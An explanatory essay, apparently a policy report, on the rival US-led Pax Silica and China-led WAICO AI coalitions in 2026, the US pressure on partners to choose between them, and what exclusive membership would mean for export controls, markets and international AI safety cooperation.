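# Pressure to Choose an AI Bloc and Its Effects on International Safety Cooperation

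## The two AI coalitions and the demand to choose between them

In 2026 the United States and China each led an international coalition on artificial intelligence (AI), and US officials began to say that a country could not properly belong to both. The American coalition, Pax Silica, is a non-binding partnership on the supply chains behind AI and computer chips, which the US State Department launched in December 2025. The Chinese one is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body with its seat in Shanghai that 29 states founded in July 2026. Each could become the core of an AI bloc, meaning a group of states that coordinate AI supply, technology and rules around one leading power. Forced alignment is pressure on a state to join one bloc and give up its ties with the other, with a threat to withdraw access or membership behind it. ("Alignment" in this sense is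 a matter of diplomacy and has nothing to do with whether an AI system shares human values.)

The dispute matters for safety because the two leading powers build most of the strongest AI systems, and an accident or misuse in one country can harm others. States would need to agree on how to test these systems and set up channels for reporting incidents, both between the blocs and within them.

### The AI stack and the leverage it gives

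AI depends on several layers of industry, known as the AI stack: minerals and energy at the bottom, then chips, data centres, models and, at the top, applications. No country controls every layer, but a few companies or countries dominate some of them. Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, in *Pax Silica*, counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where a single region has over 65% of the world market. American firms such as Nvidia dominate chip design, TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML has a near-monopoly on the lithography machines that print their circuits. China does almost 90% of the world's rare-earth refining. The United States has about 75% of the capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and all other countries together about 10%, according to figures from a UN scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI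 summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

A government with legal authority over one of these points can block the product. It usually does so with an export control, a legal limit on selling or sending a technology abroad. From about 1950 to 1994, Western states jointly restricted sales to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. Under today's Foreign Direct Product Rule, US law can cover goods that a foreign factory makes with US technology, and according to the Elcano Royal Institute, even a minimal amount of that technology is enough to block a sale to China. ASML had to stop selling its advanced machines there, and South Korean memory makers cut back after direct pressure from Washington. The US government can also limit where a foreign buyer sends a chip next, which is called a re-export control. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion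 Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration later dropped, would have rationed advanced chips by country.

None of this amounts to a full embargo. In December 2025, the month it launched Pax Silica, the US government authorised sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

AI models give governments a different kind of leverage, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can cut off a customer, and a government can order it to do so. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot cut off access after release but can withhold its next model. Chinese open-weight models have gained quickly on closed American systems, but by August 2026 the Chinese government was itself considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, as Reuters (2026) reported in *US to tell partners they must pick sides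 in AI race*. China also has leverage through minerals, which it used to retaliate in the tariff war that President Donald Trump began in 2025. For countries like Britain and Germany, which have no powerful frontier model of their own, access to advanced AI "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing", according to two Carnegie Endowment researchers quoted in *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026).

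### Four degrees of pressure

A leading power can seek partners in four increasingly forceful ways, not all of them coercive. The mildest is an invitation to join, with no reward or penalty attached. An inducement adds a reward, such as investment or training, that a state can accept regardless of its dealings with the rival. Conditional access makes the reward or the technology depend on the state's conduct. The condition may be narrow, such as guarding chips against resale, or broad, such as staying out of the rival's projects. Under an ultimatum, a state that joins one coalition cannot belong to the other.

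Forced alignment in the strict sense begins partway up the scale of conditions, where they cover a state's ties with the rival bloc as well as its handling of particular goods. American chip controls were a case of narrow conditional access well before either coalition existed, because buyers get the hardware only if they accept American rules on where it may go.

### Pax Silica

The State Department convened the founding summit in Washington on 11 December 2025. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom, Israel and Singapore signed, while the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) attended without signing, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*. The Elcano analysts count those two among the original members, but the Netherlands formally joined only in June. The department's spokesperson said the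 venture was "not about isolating others", according to the Indian news site LatestLY.

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge of the initiative, has described its purpose in more combative terms. In remarks that the Hudson Institute published, he described an AI race on three fronts: making the best technology, establishing American-led systems as "the global default", and securing supply chains, where he said opponents were using dependency "as a leash". The competitive aim was never hidden, though what the signatories agreed to is a separate question.

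In the short *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories "encourage" efforts to work together on eight "strategic stacks" of the supply chain: software, frontier models, networks, computing and semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, logistics, minerals processing, and energy. They "seek" trusted information networks and "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They come closest to taking sides when they call for reducing "excessive dependencies" and for protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control", where they "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their respective policies. They also complain about overcapacity and dumping, which most readers will connect with China, though the declaration does not name China.

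The signatories do not promise anywhere in the text to stay out of another organisation. The text has no exclusivity clause, list of duties or procedure for expelling anyone. Both the Elcano researchers and Tanner and colleagues describe it as non-binding, and the verbs it uses are consistent with that. The version that NE Global printed in *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* has an extra paragraph recalling Trump's call for the United States to lead a new era of economic diplomacy. A copy on the Lithuanian government's website lacks that paragraph, perhaps because other governments found the text easier to sign without it. The signatories' commitments to each other are the same in both versions.

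India joined on 20 February 2026, at a ceremony where Helberg spoke of friends and allies facing "daily threats of economic coercion and blackmail", as reported in Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. The largest increase in membership came at a second Washington summit on 25 and 26 June, when ten new partners brought the total to 24. Tanner and colleagues name the ten, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the other fourteen.

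| Joined | Signatories |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| Between the two summits | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, UAE |
| June 2026 summit | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama |

Taiwan endorsed the principles through a separate joint statement, and more than a dozen "affiliate" countries took part in the summit without joining. The June figure appears to be the last firm count. In August, Reuters reported "about two dozen" members.

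By then membership offered some rewards, at least on paper. Members have access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. In the summer it invited bids, worth up to $50 million each, to build a cargo-verification platform that would speed qualifying shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) is sceptical of both. Its reporters could not establish how much of the fund Congress had appropriated or the department had spent, or whether anyone had won the Panama award.

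These are inducements, but the Panama scheme could become something stronger. A second phase would extend it to other Pax Silica economies, and whoever decides which shippers count as trusted also decides whose goods wait. The Elcano analysts see a similar division across the coalition between "allies" inside the supply chain and "clients" who may go on buying chips and models on Washington's terms. They expect allies to be supplied first in a shortage.

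### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit the United States and 34 partners also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually shortened to the AI Opportunity Statement. It is looser than the declaration and drew a wider group of signatories, who set out three priorities. They support "pro-innovation regulation", meaning rules that attract investment and let companies test, deploy and scale AI systems. They plan joint research on energy, critical minerals and semiconductors, and will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries. They also want private industry to lead, with venture capital flowing across borders and wider access to computing power.

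The only hint of a bloc is the word "our" in "our AI stack", which suggests a common product line that the group would sell to others, presumably in competition with a Chinese one. But the signatories endorse "both open and closed-source models", without excluding the open models that Chinese companies offer, and they again accept no limit on joining other bodies. The word "safety" appears in neither this statement nor the Pax Silica Declaration. Both refer often to "trusted" and "secure" technology, which concerns who supplies a system and who can access it. The signatories do not address whether the system behaves dangerously.

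The statement exerts only mild pressure, as an invitation that carries the prospect of some business. Reuters says its signatories agreed only "symbolically" on a common purpose with the United States.

### WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping took up the idea at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. On 16 July 2026, three weeks after the American summit, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists ten African and twelve Asian signatories, and the others include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Kazakhstan, a Pax Silica member since June, was one of the founders.

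Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania followed the next day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These signatures brought the total to 37. By 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was putting the number of founding members at 38, Cao and Sun (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a dispatch for the state news agency Xinhua.

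WAICO has the weightier legal form of the two coalitions. Its founding document is a treaty, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes as creating an "independent intergovernmental international organization". States must take further steps after signing. China's legislature was the first to ratify the agreement, on 6 November, and the Russian government accepted it on 18 November and instructed its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, as Kazakov (2026) reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Chinese officials were still talking that month about bringing the organisation into operation.

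Members' obligations under the treaty look modest. Most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from official summaries, the fullest being Sun and Zhou's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), written for Xinhua. The treaty covers the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision procedure and membership rules. Work is to begin in three areas: building AI capacity in developing countries through training, joint research and technical cooperation; matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and supporting open-source projects; and backing the United Nations as the centre of AI governance. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists harmonising technical standards and making different countries' systems work together.

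Sun and Zhou also report an assurance that joining does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties and will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. They attribute this only to "relevant parties", so for now it carries only the weight of a government briefing, which is less than that of a treaty clause. But it is consistent with everything else Chinese officials have said in public, and none of the summaries mentions a duty to buy Chinese technology or to leave another group. They also don't mention any duty to test AI systems or report incidents, although the Foreign Ministry does name "safe" development among the organisation's aims.

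China therefore invites countries to join and offers them inducements, chiefly the promise of technology and training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Chan and Tang that Beijing takes the softer approach because it has to court third countries to build an alternative coalition, whereas Washington already has a network of allies. That reason could lapse, and Beijing has the means to attach conditions later, since it restricts minerals exports when it wants to and has considered restricting its best models.

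### The draft letter and what followed

In mid-August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft said, and countries should "choose deliberately". It described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and said it "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations of their members conflict with American expectations.

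The drafters named neither China nor WAICO, but a US official told Reuters anonymously that the purpose was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". The official also said it was hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while signing up for an initiative "designed by China". Reuters described the penalty as exclusion from the American coalition.

The drafters' claim does not appear in the declaration. The declaration uses the noun "commitment" twice, once for advancing prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and once for "a more prosperous future". Neither passage addresses what else a signatory may join. The choice of addressees is also odd. The AI Opportunity Statement has 35 signatories and the declaration has 24, so at least eleven of the statement's signatories had never signed the declaration whose meaning the letter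 was explaining. They could lose only a chance of future membership. The word "duplicative" is a stretch as well, since Pax Silica is mainly about supply chains and WAICO has so far been mainly about training and access. They overlap in their ambition to supply the rest of the world with AI.

The threat still has force because the United States can apply an exclusivity rule as its own policy, even though the members never agreed to one. The declaration confers no rights, so the United States can withhold investment or favourable treatment from a member for any reason without breaking a promise.

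It is not known whether the letter was ever sent. The draft was undated, Reuters could not determine when the department meant to send it or whether officials would amend it first, and the department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". Chan and Tang reported that by late October the State Department was taking the same position on the record, saying that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while "substantively engaging in initiatives" with a rival vision for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI.

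The two wordings set different tests for governments with ties to both coalitions. The August draft's test was membership, which is easy to check. The October test was substantive engagement, so a country could hold a seat in Shanghai, send a junior official to the meetings and argue that it had passed. The department set no deadline, named no organisation and did not say what a country would lose besides the status of trusted partner. On the scale above, the draft is an ultimatum, though it may never have been received. The October statement is conditional access of the broad kind, and it is the clearest instance of forced alignment that the US government has openly acknowledged.

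### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 Helberg convened a "Founders Retreat" at which ten governments signed a second Pax Silica text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The ten were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. The declaration's stated concern is the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, adoption of advanced AI, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience.

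They again did not name China, though they objected to economic coercion and non-market practices, and they imposed no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes. They left open how the groups will work and how they will be funded. Bureaucracy Times still put the number of signatories at ten in an article published on 3 December but datelined 17 November, and no later signatory is known.

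The list of absentees is more informative than the text. All seven founders signed, along with India, Qatar and the UAE, but none of the ten partners that had joined in June did, including the European Union, Germany and Kazakhstan. The event's title suggests a restricted guest list, so the absent partners did not necessarily refuse. Still, the work on technology security, where members would settle how to keep sensitive technology from reaching China, has begun in a smaller group than the full coalition. If the ten signatories agree on safeguards and then share chips or models more freely with states that adopt them, they will have created a narrow kind of conditional access, much closer to an export-control club than to the open partnership of the previous December.

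## The case for making partners choose

The officials who built Pax Silica did not at first ask anyone to choose. At a press briefing the week after the launch, Jacob Helberg described the initiative as cooperation to strengthen supply chains among members, with no penalty for outsiders such as China, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. Eight months later, his department had a draft letter telling partners that they could not belong to both coalitions.

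Read literally, the two positions are compatible. The draft would penalise members, and China would lose nothing it already had. WAICO did not exist in December 2025, so there was no rival membership to object to then. Helberg had also been open about wanting the coalition to put China at a disadvantage. Gizmodo reported that, around the time of the launch, he told Politico that partners with aligned policies could "basically block" the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, by keeping China from buying ports and transport corridors.

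His remarks at the Hudson Institute in January are harder to square with the draft. A journalist asked whether Kazakhstan, Vietnam and other mineral-rich countries on good terms with Beijing were too much "on the fence" to join. Helberg said probably not, because to compete "you have to meet people where they are", and minerals were "just not that sensitive" compared with chip manufacturing. He also rejected a "purity test" for countries that had done business with China, saying Washington would soon run out of friends. He preferred to "trust but verify", with strict standards and specific safeguards for the most sensitive technology. Kazakhstan mainly offers uranium and other minerals, so it easily meets the standard he described in January, but it fails the August test because of its signature in Shanghai.

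Anyone who defends the draft therefore has to explain why safeguards graded by sensitivity are not enough. US officials have mostly answered in fragments, and some of the coalition's supporters do not ask for exclusivity at all. Jeffrey Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, calls it the best-placed grouping of its kind for keeping American technological leadership, but his advice is to deliver projects and investment. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* counts it as a distinctive feature that the coalition tries to build an economic order and does not simply tell countries to avoid business with Beijing. The strongest case for exclusivity combines what Helberg and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, have said about the coalition with an older argument about safety. It has four premises:

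1. A partner with ties to both sides is a route for leakage, the arrival of controlled technology at a forbidden destination through smuggling, resale, espionage or lax licensing.
2. Joint investment and the sharing of sensitive technology need trust, and double membership weakens it.
3. A larger market around one AI stack sets the technical defaults for the rest of the world.
4. A secure lead gives the leading side time for safety work, and leverage to bring its rival to terms.

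### Leakage through a partner with ties to both sides

Helberg said in January that the administration wants "everyone on the American stack", but that every export spreads the technology more widely and erodes the country's "qualitative edge". He proposed managing this trade-off with technical safeguards.

One argument for exclusivity is that American officials cannot watch every data centre abroad, so they depend on host governments to inspect sites, refuse licences and prosecute smugglers. A government that also relies on Beijing for training, models or investment has more to lose by prosecuting a Chinese buyer. Joint projects with China also give Chinese engineers legitimate reasons to be near the equipment. Apparently sound safeguards could then fail because the host government does not want to enforce them, and Washington might find out only years later, whereas it can check a country's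 bloc membership in advance.

Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both coalitions by August, and so far its case gives this argument little support. Its published summary of the WAICO agreement mentions no commitments on data sharing, computing access, procurement or controlled technology, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). The government has also tightened its law on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and tracks their movement electronically. The news site still sees a risk in how members carry out the agreement, and considers it greater for projects involving advanced technology or data than for mines.

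American policy towards China itself narrows the premise further. At the December briefing, Helberg defended the decision to let Nvidia sell some AI chips there, saying the administration had "struck the right balance". If one of those chips reached China through a third country, Washington could object to the particular buyer, but hardly to China having the chip. The worry about leakage is strongest for technology the United States still withholds, such as its best chips and the machines that make them.

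The premise would be false if controlled goods were diverted through exclusive members at the same rate, relative to the volume shipped there, as through comparable states that belong to both coalitions. Nobody can make that comparison yet, because only one state is known to belong to both and the Chinese organisation is barely operating, so the nearest substitute is CoCom's record.

### Trust and shared investment

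At the Hudson event, Helberg spoke of "a generational decision about integrating our supply chains" with trusted countries. He did not want to wake up and read that a foreign military owned a partner's biggest port. Dependence is the danger here, even if no technology leaks. A mine, refinery or chip factory takes years to pay for itself, and once partners have organised their production around it, anyone who can pressure the host country can also pressure them.

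Exclusivity would work as a screening device, because a country that gives up something of value to join shows more clearly that it means to stay than one that joins everything. The anonymous US official's remark to Reuters about trusted partners rests on roughly this reasoning. Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, reads the remark to mean that Washington now treats neutrality as defection. Helberg had already expressed a similar idea in December, when he said that the department assessed candidates on their alignment with US geopolitical priorities as well as on what they could add to the supply chain.

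But partners also have to trust Washington. In June the Commerce Department forced the American AI company Anthropic to disable its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national", The National reported. The order therefore covered citizens of Pax Silica members, even members that had no ties with China to give up. A State Department representative defended it by saying that American dominance and the protection of critical technology were compatible, and that the coalition rested on "exactly" that understanding. A government weighing an exclusive commitment might instead conclude that joining would not secure its access to American models. The Atlantic Council piece argues that members also have to see value in the coalition "beyond the next three years", after the present administration has left office.

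Investment terms are a fair test of whether double membership damages trust. If companies and member governments put as much money and technology into double members as into similar exclusive ones, at the same price and with the same safeguards, then it does no damage that matters. The Times of Central Asia describes two early cases in Kazakhstan: a US-supported tungsten project that was still moving forward in August, after the signing in Shanghai, and a planned gallium plant with a long-term supply agreement from Mitsubishi. If the backers withdrew or demanded harder terms because of WAICO, that would support the premise that double membership damages trust. But it would be weak evidence about chips or models, because Helberg himself saw the least danger in minerals.

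### One market and its technical defaults

Helberg compares the AI market to app stores, where people want the one with the most apps, and says "exquisite technology that no one uses" will not win the race. Users attract developers, who write software for the chips and models those users already have. The next buyer then finds more tools and more trained staff on that stack, and everyone else has to work with its interfaces and security practices. Helberg also wants to compete in mobile networks, because most people reach AI through their phones.

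He is therefore impatient with countries that want a complete stack of their own. In an essay published on 23 June, two days before the Washington summit, he argued that they would spend enormous sums reproducing technology that already exists. The news site Decode39 summarises this as "duplication rather than innovation".

Kratsios made the fullest sales pitch for the American stack in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), delivered in New Delhi in February. He said that more than three quarters of the billion people using leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. He announced new financing programmes for developing countries, volunteers to help them deploy AI, and a National Champions Initiative to integrate partner countries' own companies into the American stack. He also promised "winning on the merits", in open competition and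 without "vendor-lock-in". The speech supports selling to as many countries as possible, including those that also buy from China.

An exclusivity rule enlarges the American market only if enough countries choose Washington. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a hedging country (one that keeps useful ties with both rivals) would buy 60% of its AI from American suppliers if left alone. Faced with a choice, it would buy 90% from them if it sided with Washington and 20% if it sided with Beijing. Let *p* be the probability that it chooses Washington. The rule increases expected American sales only if

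0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) > 0.6,

which means that *p* has to be above about 57%. If the country would have bought 75% from American suppliers anyway, the threshold rises to about 79%. The better the American product already sells, the more Washington risks by forcing the issue.

The premise would fail as an argument for exclusivity if market data showed that countries facing the choice ended up using less American technology than similar countries that Washington had not pressed to choose. The data would have to include open-weight models, since a rule about governments' memberships does not stop a company from downloading a Chinese one. In June, some weeks before the draft letter became public, Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, predicted that much of the world would "at least on the margin" prefer those models to American frontier systems, according to Axios' *China's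 AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). He linked this to growing calls for AI sovereignty.

### Time for safety and leverage over the rival

People outside the administration make the safety argument. They fear that developers in a close race will skimp on testing, so they think a comfortable lead for one side is safer than a tie.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known version of this argument in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", calling it the "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment until it had a clear lead, even a temporary one. It would use military superiority as a stick and offer a widening circle of countries a share in the benefits of AI in exchange for their support. Amodei hoped that isolated adversaries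 would eventually decide that accepting the same bargain was better than continuing to compete. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", he tied the lead more closely to safety, arguing that withholding chips from autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully.

The plan offers third countries the benefits in return for political support, which comes close to exclusive membership. Pax Silica is an odd fit for the plan, though, because its members include Qatar, the UAE and Kazakhstan, which are not democracies. The Nvidia sales also conflict with the plan to delay China's access to chips.

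In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge (2024) proposes an institutional version, in which the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models in one public-private partnership. His main analogy is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies help pay for an American-led project and receive access according to what they contribute. Since these countries make nearly all the most advanced chips, he expects the partnership to have a clear lead over any Chinese project, which would give it time for rigorous testing. He ranks it against a corporate project and a purely American one on seven properties. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, offered as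 a contribution to an unsettled debate.

Belfield also explains how a lead might get a rival to negotiate. A state that cannot win the race can accept American hegemony, negotiate, or threaten coercion, from sanctions and cyberattacks up to military strikes. He thinks allies make negotiation more likely because the leading state would struggle to plan a surprise attack in secret with so many governments and companies involved. The partners would also need risk assessments and test results for their own use, and could give the rival redacted copies to reassure it. In the last stage of his plan, the project could become the main site for the kind of monitoring used in arms control.

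This argument would be weaker if companies in the leading bloc did not test longer or delay releases as their lead over China grew. That is quite possible, because they would still be competing with each other. The argument would also be weaker if Beijing became less willing to negotiate as it fell behind, or turned to coercion. Belfield adds that his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if progress came to depend less on computing power, for instance through large algorithmic advances, because control of chips would then no longer secure the lead.

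Even if the argument for a lead is sound, partners need to leave WAICO only if their double membership would shorten that lead meaningfully. The case for making them choose therefore depends again on leakage, and it is difficult to see how Kazakhstan's uranium would shorten the lead.

### A closed supply chain without a closed door on safety

The officials applying the pressure have not promised to use a lead in AI to improve safety. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said in New Delhi, where he argued that a focus on safety and speculative risks protects incumbents and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. At the June summit, Helberg said that governments should view AI through the "lens of opportunity" and not primarily as something to restrict.

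Both men acknowledge some dangers. Helberg sees threats to critical infrastructure and cyber security, and he defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models, so that attackers could not use them against friendly countries. Kratsios supports sector-specific regulation and industry-led standards for AI agents. But they object to international bodies with authority over how countries govern AI.

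Belfield wants both the allied lead and the international bodies. He would create an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to harmonise and monitor national regulation. Under a separate chips agreement, only states with a regulatory regime certified by that agency could import the most advanced chips. This is also a strict form of conditional access, but a state qualifies by regulating its own AI developers, regardless of which other organisations it has joined. Belfield calls a joint US-Chinese AI project "neither feasible nor desirable", so his position does not come from softness towards China.

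The Atlantic Council piece falls between the two, suggesting that Pax Silica could become a "de facto global AI regulatory zone" with common standards inside the coalition. Kratsios favors open competition for customers but rejects global rules, which is almost the reverse of Belfield's plan. A government could close its chip supply chain to China and still agree with Beijing on how to test dangerous models, or it could sell to every country without making any such agreement.

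## The cases against exclusive membership

Three groups with little else in common oppose an exclusivity rule, and a reader could accept any one group's case while rejecting the other two. Chinese officials object to blocs that shut China out. Many middle powers, meaning states with real economic or technical weight that cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI, mostly fear relying on a single supplier, whichever country it comes from. Some safety researchers and diplomats care less about who sells AI to whom, and want states to keep working together on accidents and misuse while they compete.

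### Beijing's case for open membership

Five days after Reuters published *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the draft letter. The ministry's spokesman, Lin Jian, said that every country had the right to choose its own partners and that China "firmly opposes forcing countries to take sides or creating bloc confrontation on AI" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on August 19, 2026*).

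Chinese officials base their case against exclusive membership on the claim that AI does not belong to a few countries. In June, spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). Xi made a similar argument in his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the day after states signed the WAICO treaty. He called AI a product of humanity's collective wisdom and said no single country should develop it as "a solo performance" (Xi, *Full text*, 2026). He then offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres run with six regional groupings such as the African Union and the Arab League, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

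UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same audience that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His statement supports Beijing's principle, but it would apply equally to a small group run from Shanghai.

Evidence suggests that most countries have been left out so far. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites a UN count in which only seven of 193 member states took part in all seven of the main recent AI governance initiatives, and 118 took part in none. It also reports that Africa has less than 1% of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Relative to income, African buyers pay 10 to 30 times as much for AI chips as buyers in rich countries. Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences,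 and Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the study for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. The drafting team came from Chinese institutions, and much of the text follows the official Chinese line. The study is dated November 2025, before Pax Silica or WAICO existed, so it responds to American export controls and not to the draft letter.

WAICO's treaty backs the principle of openness with some legal provisions. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, finds that any state may apply to join and that the treaty sets no criteria, although the organisation's Council must approve each application. Members will work only on civilian AI. The Council seeks consensus, but if it can't reach one, it decides by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of all members. If all 38 founding members ratified,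 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could pass a decision, so this rule gives China no veto. A member can leave with a year's notice.

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that the Council can also admit non-members as observers. A Pax Silica member that only observed would pass the August draft's membership test but might not pass the October test of substantive engagement. Cao and Sun reported that in November, after China ratified the treaty, its foreign ministry was still inviting more states to join.

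The other half of Beijing's case is that technological blockades erode shared rules. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that export controls and "small cliques" with their own access standards could damage trust between states. Governments would then treat the transparency of algorithms, data flows and shared computing as political matters and restrict what they tell each other, leaving nobody with enough information to assess cross-border risks or respond well. The researchers also argue that the controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. Chinese commentators made a similar argument about the draft letter. In *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, an article by Qi and Yin (2026) for the state-run Global Times, Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies said Washington was drawing a "digital curtain" that could leave the world with two sets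 of AI standards.

This is plausible, but Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue it in general terms and give no example of an export control blocking a warning or spoiling a joint test. They object to limits on technology that one side sets alone, but they want international rules for sensitive resources, including computing power and open-source algorithms, and better tracing of how AI is ultimately used.

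### Openness and Chinese influence

An organisation open to everyone can still serve its founder. *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order* (Vaknin, 2026), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, calls WAICO a mechanism for spreading Chinese technology and deepening Chinese influence. Countries that adopt Chinese models build applications on them and train staff to use them, so switching becomes more expensive each year. This is Helberg's argument about app stores, applied to the Chinese side. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China likewise sees WAICO as a way to move developing countries onto the Chinese AI stack. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, from CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, attributes the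 influence to more routine work, because an institution that convenes governments, trains officials and sets technical standards gradually changes what its members regard as normal.

The treaty's terms offer some support for this worry. It takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras warns that a tiny membership would defeat the purpose of an international organisation. China has ratified and the Russian government has accepted the agreement, so one more state might be enough. Those three could adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations before most of the founders had a vote. *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), from the German domain registry DENIC, notes that the treaty also gives non-state representatives no role, so independent researchers will have no formal position from which to object.

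Beijing's support for the United Nations is also open to question. Zhou Haibing, a senior Chinese planning official, called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance in China Daily's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026). When a journalist asked a month later how WAICO would relate to the UN's work on AI, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian listed China's past support for UN resolutions but did not define the relationship (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*). Magliveras points out that current UN initiatives cannot produce binding law. If WAICO produced binding law, the UN would find it hard to ignore.

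China's official reply is thin. When a journalist raised the charge that China wanted dominance and that its open-source AI was a trap, spokesperson Lin Jian said that China opposed ideological dividing lines and technological blockades and was ready to share its experience, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*. He did not address whether China would gain influence.

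A better reply would be to concede the influence and ask what members have to give up. Washington also says it wants its systems to be the global default. A WAICO member can keep buying American chips and, as far as the treaty's published terms show, join Pax Silica. It can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, which Vaknin accepts can reduce dependence on the supplier. According to a Tsinghua University study that Vaknin cites, WAICO could be distinctive partly because it sets no conditions about a member's political system. There is also a precedent for double membership, since Israel joined the Chinese-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015 while remaining a close American partner. Vaknin thinks AI is too central to the rivalry for Israel to repeat this, and advises it to stay out of WAICO.

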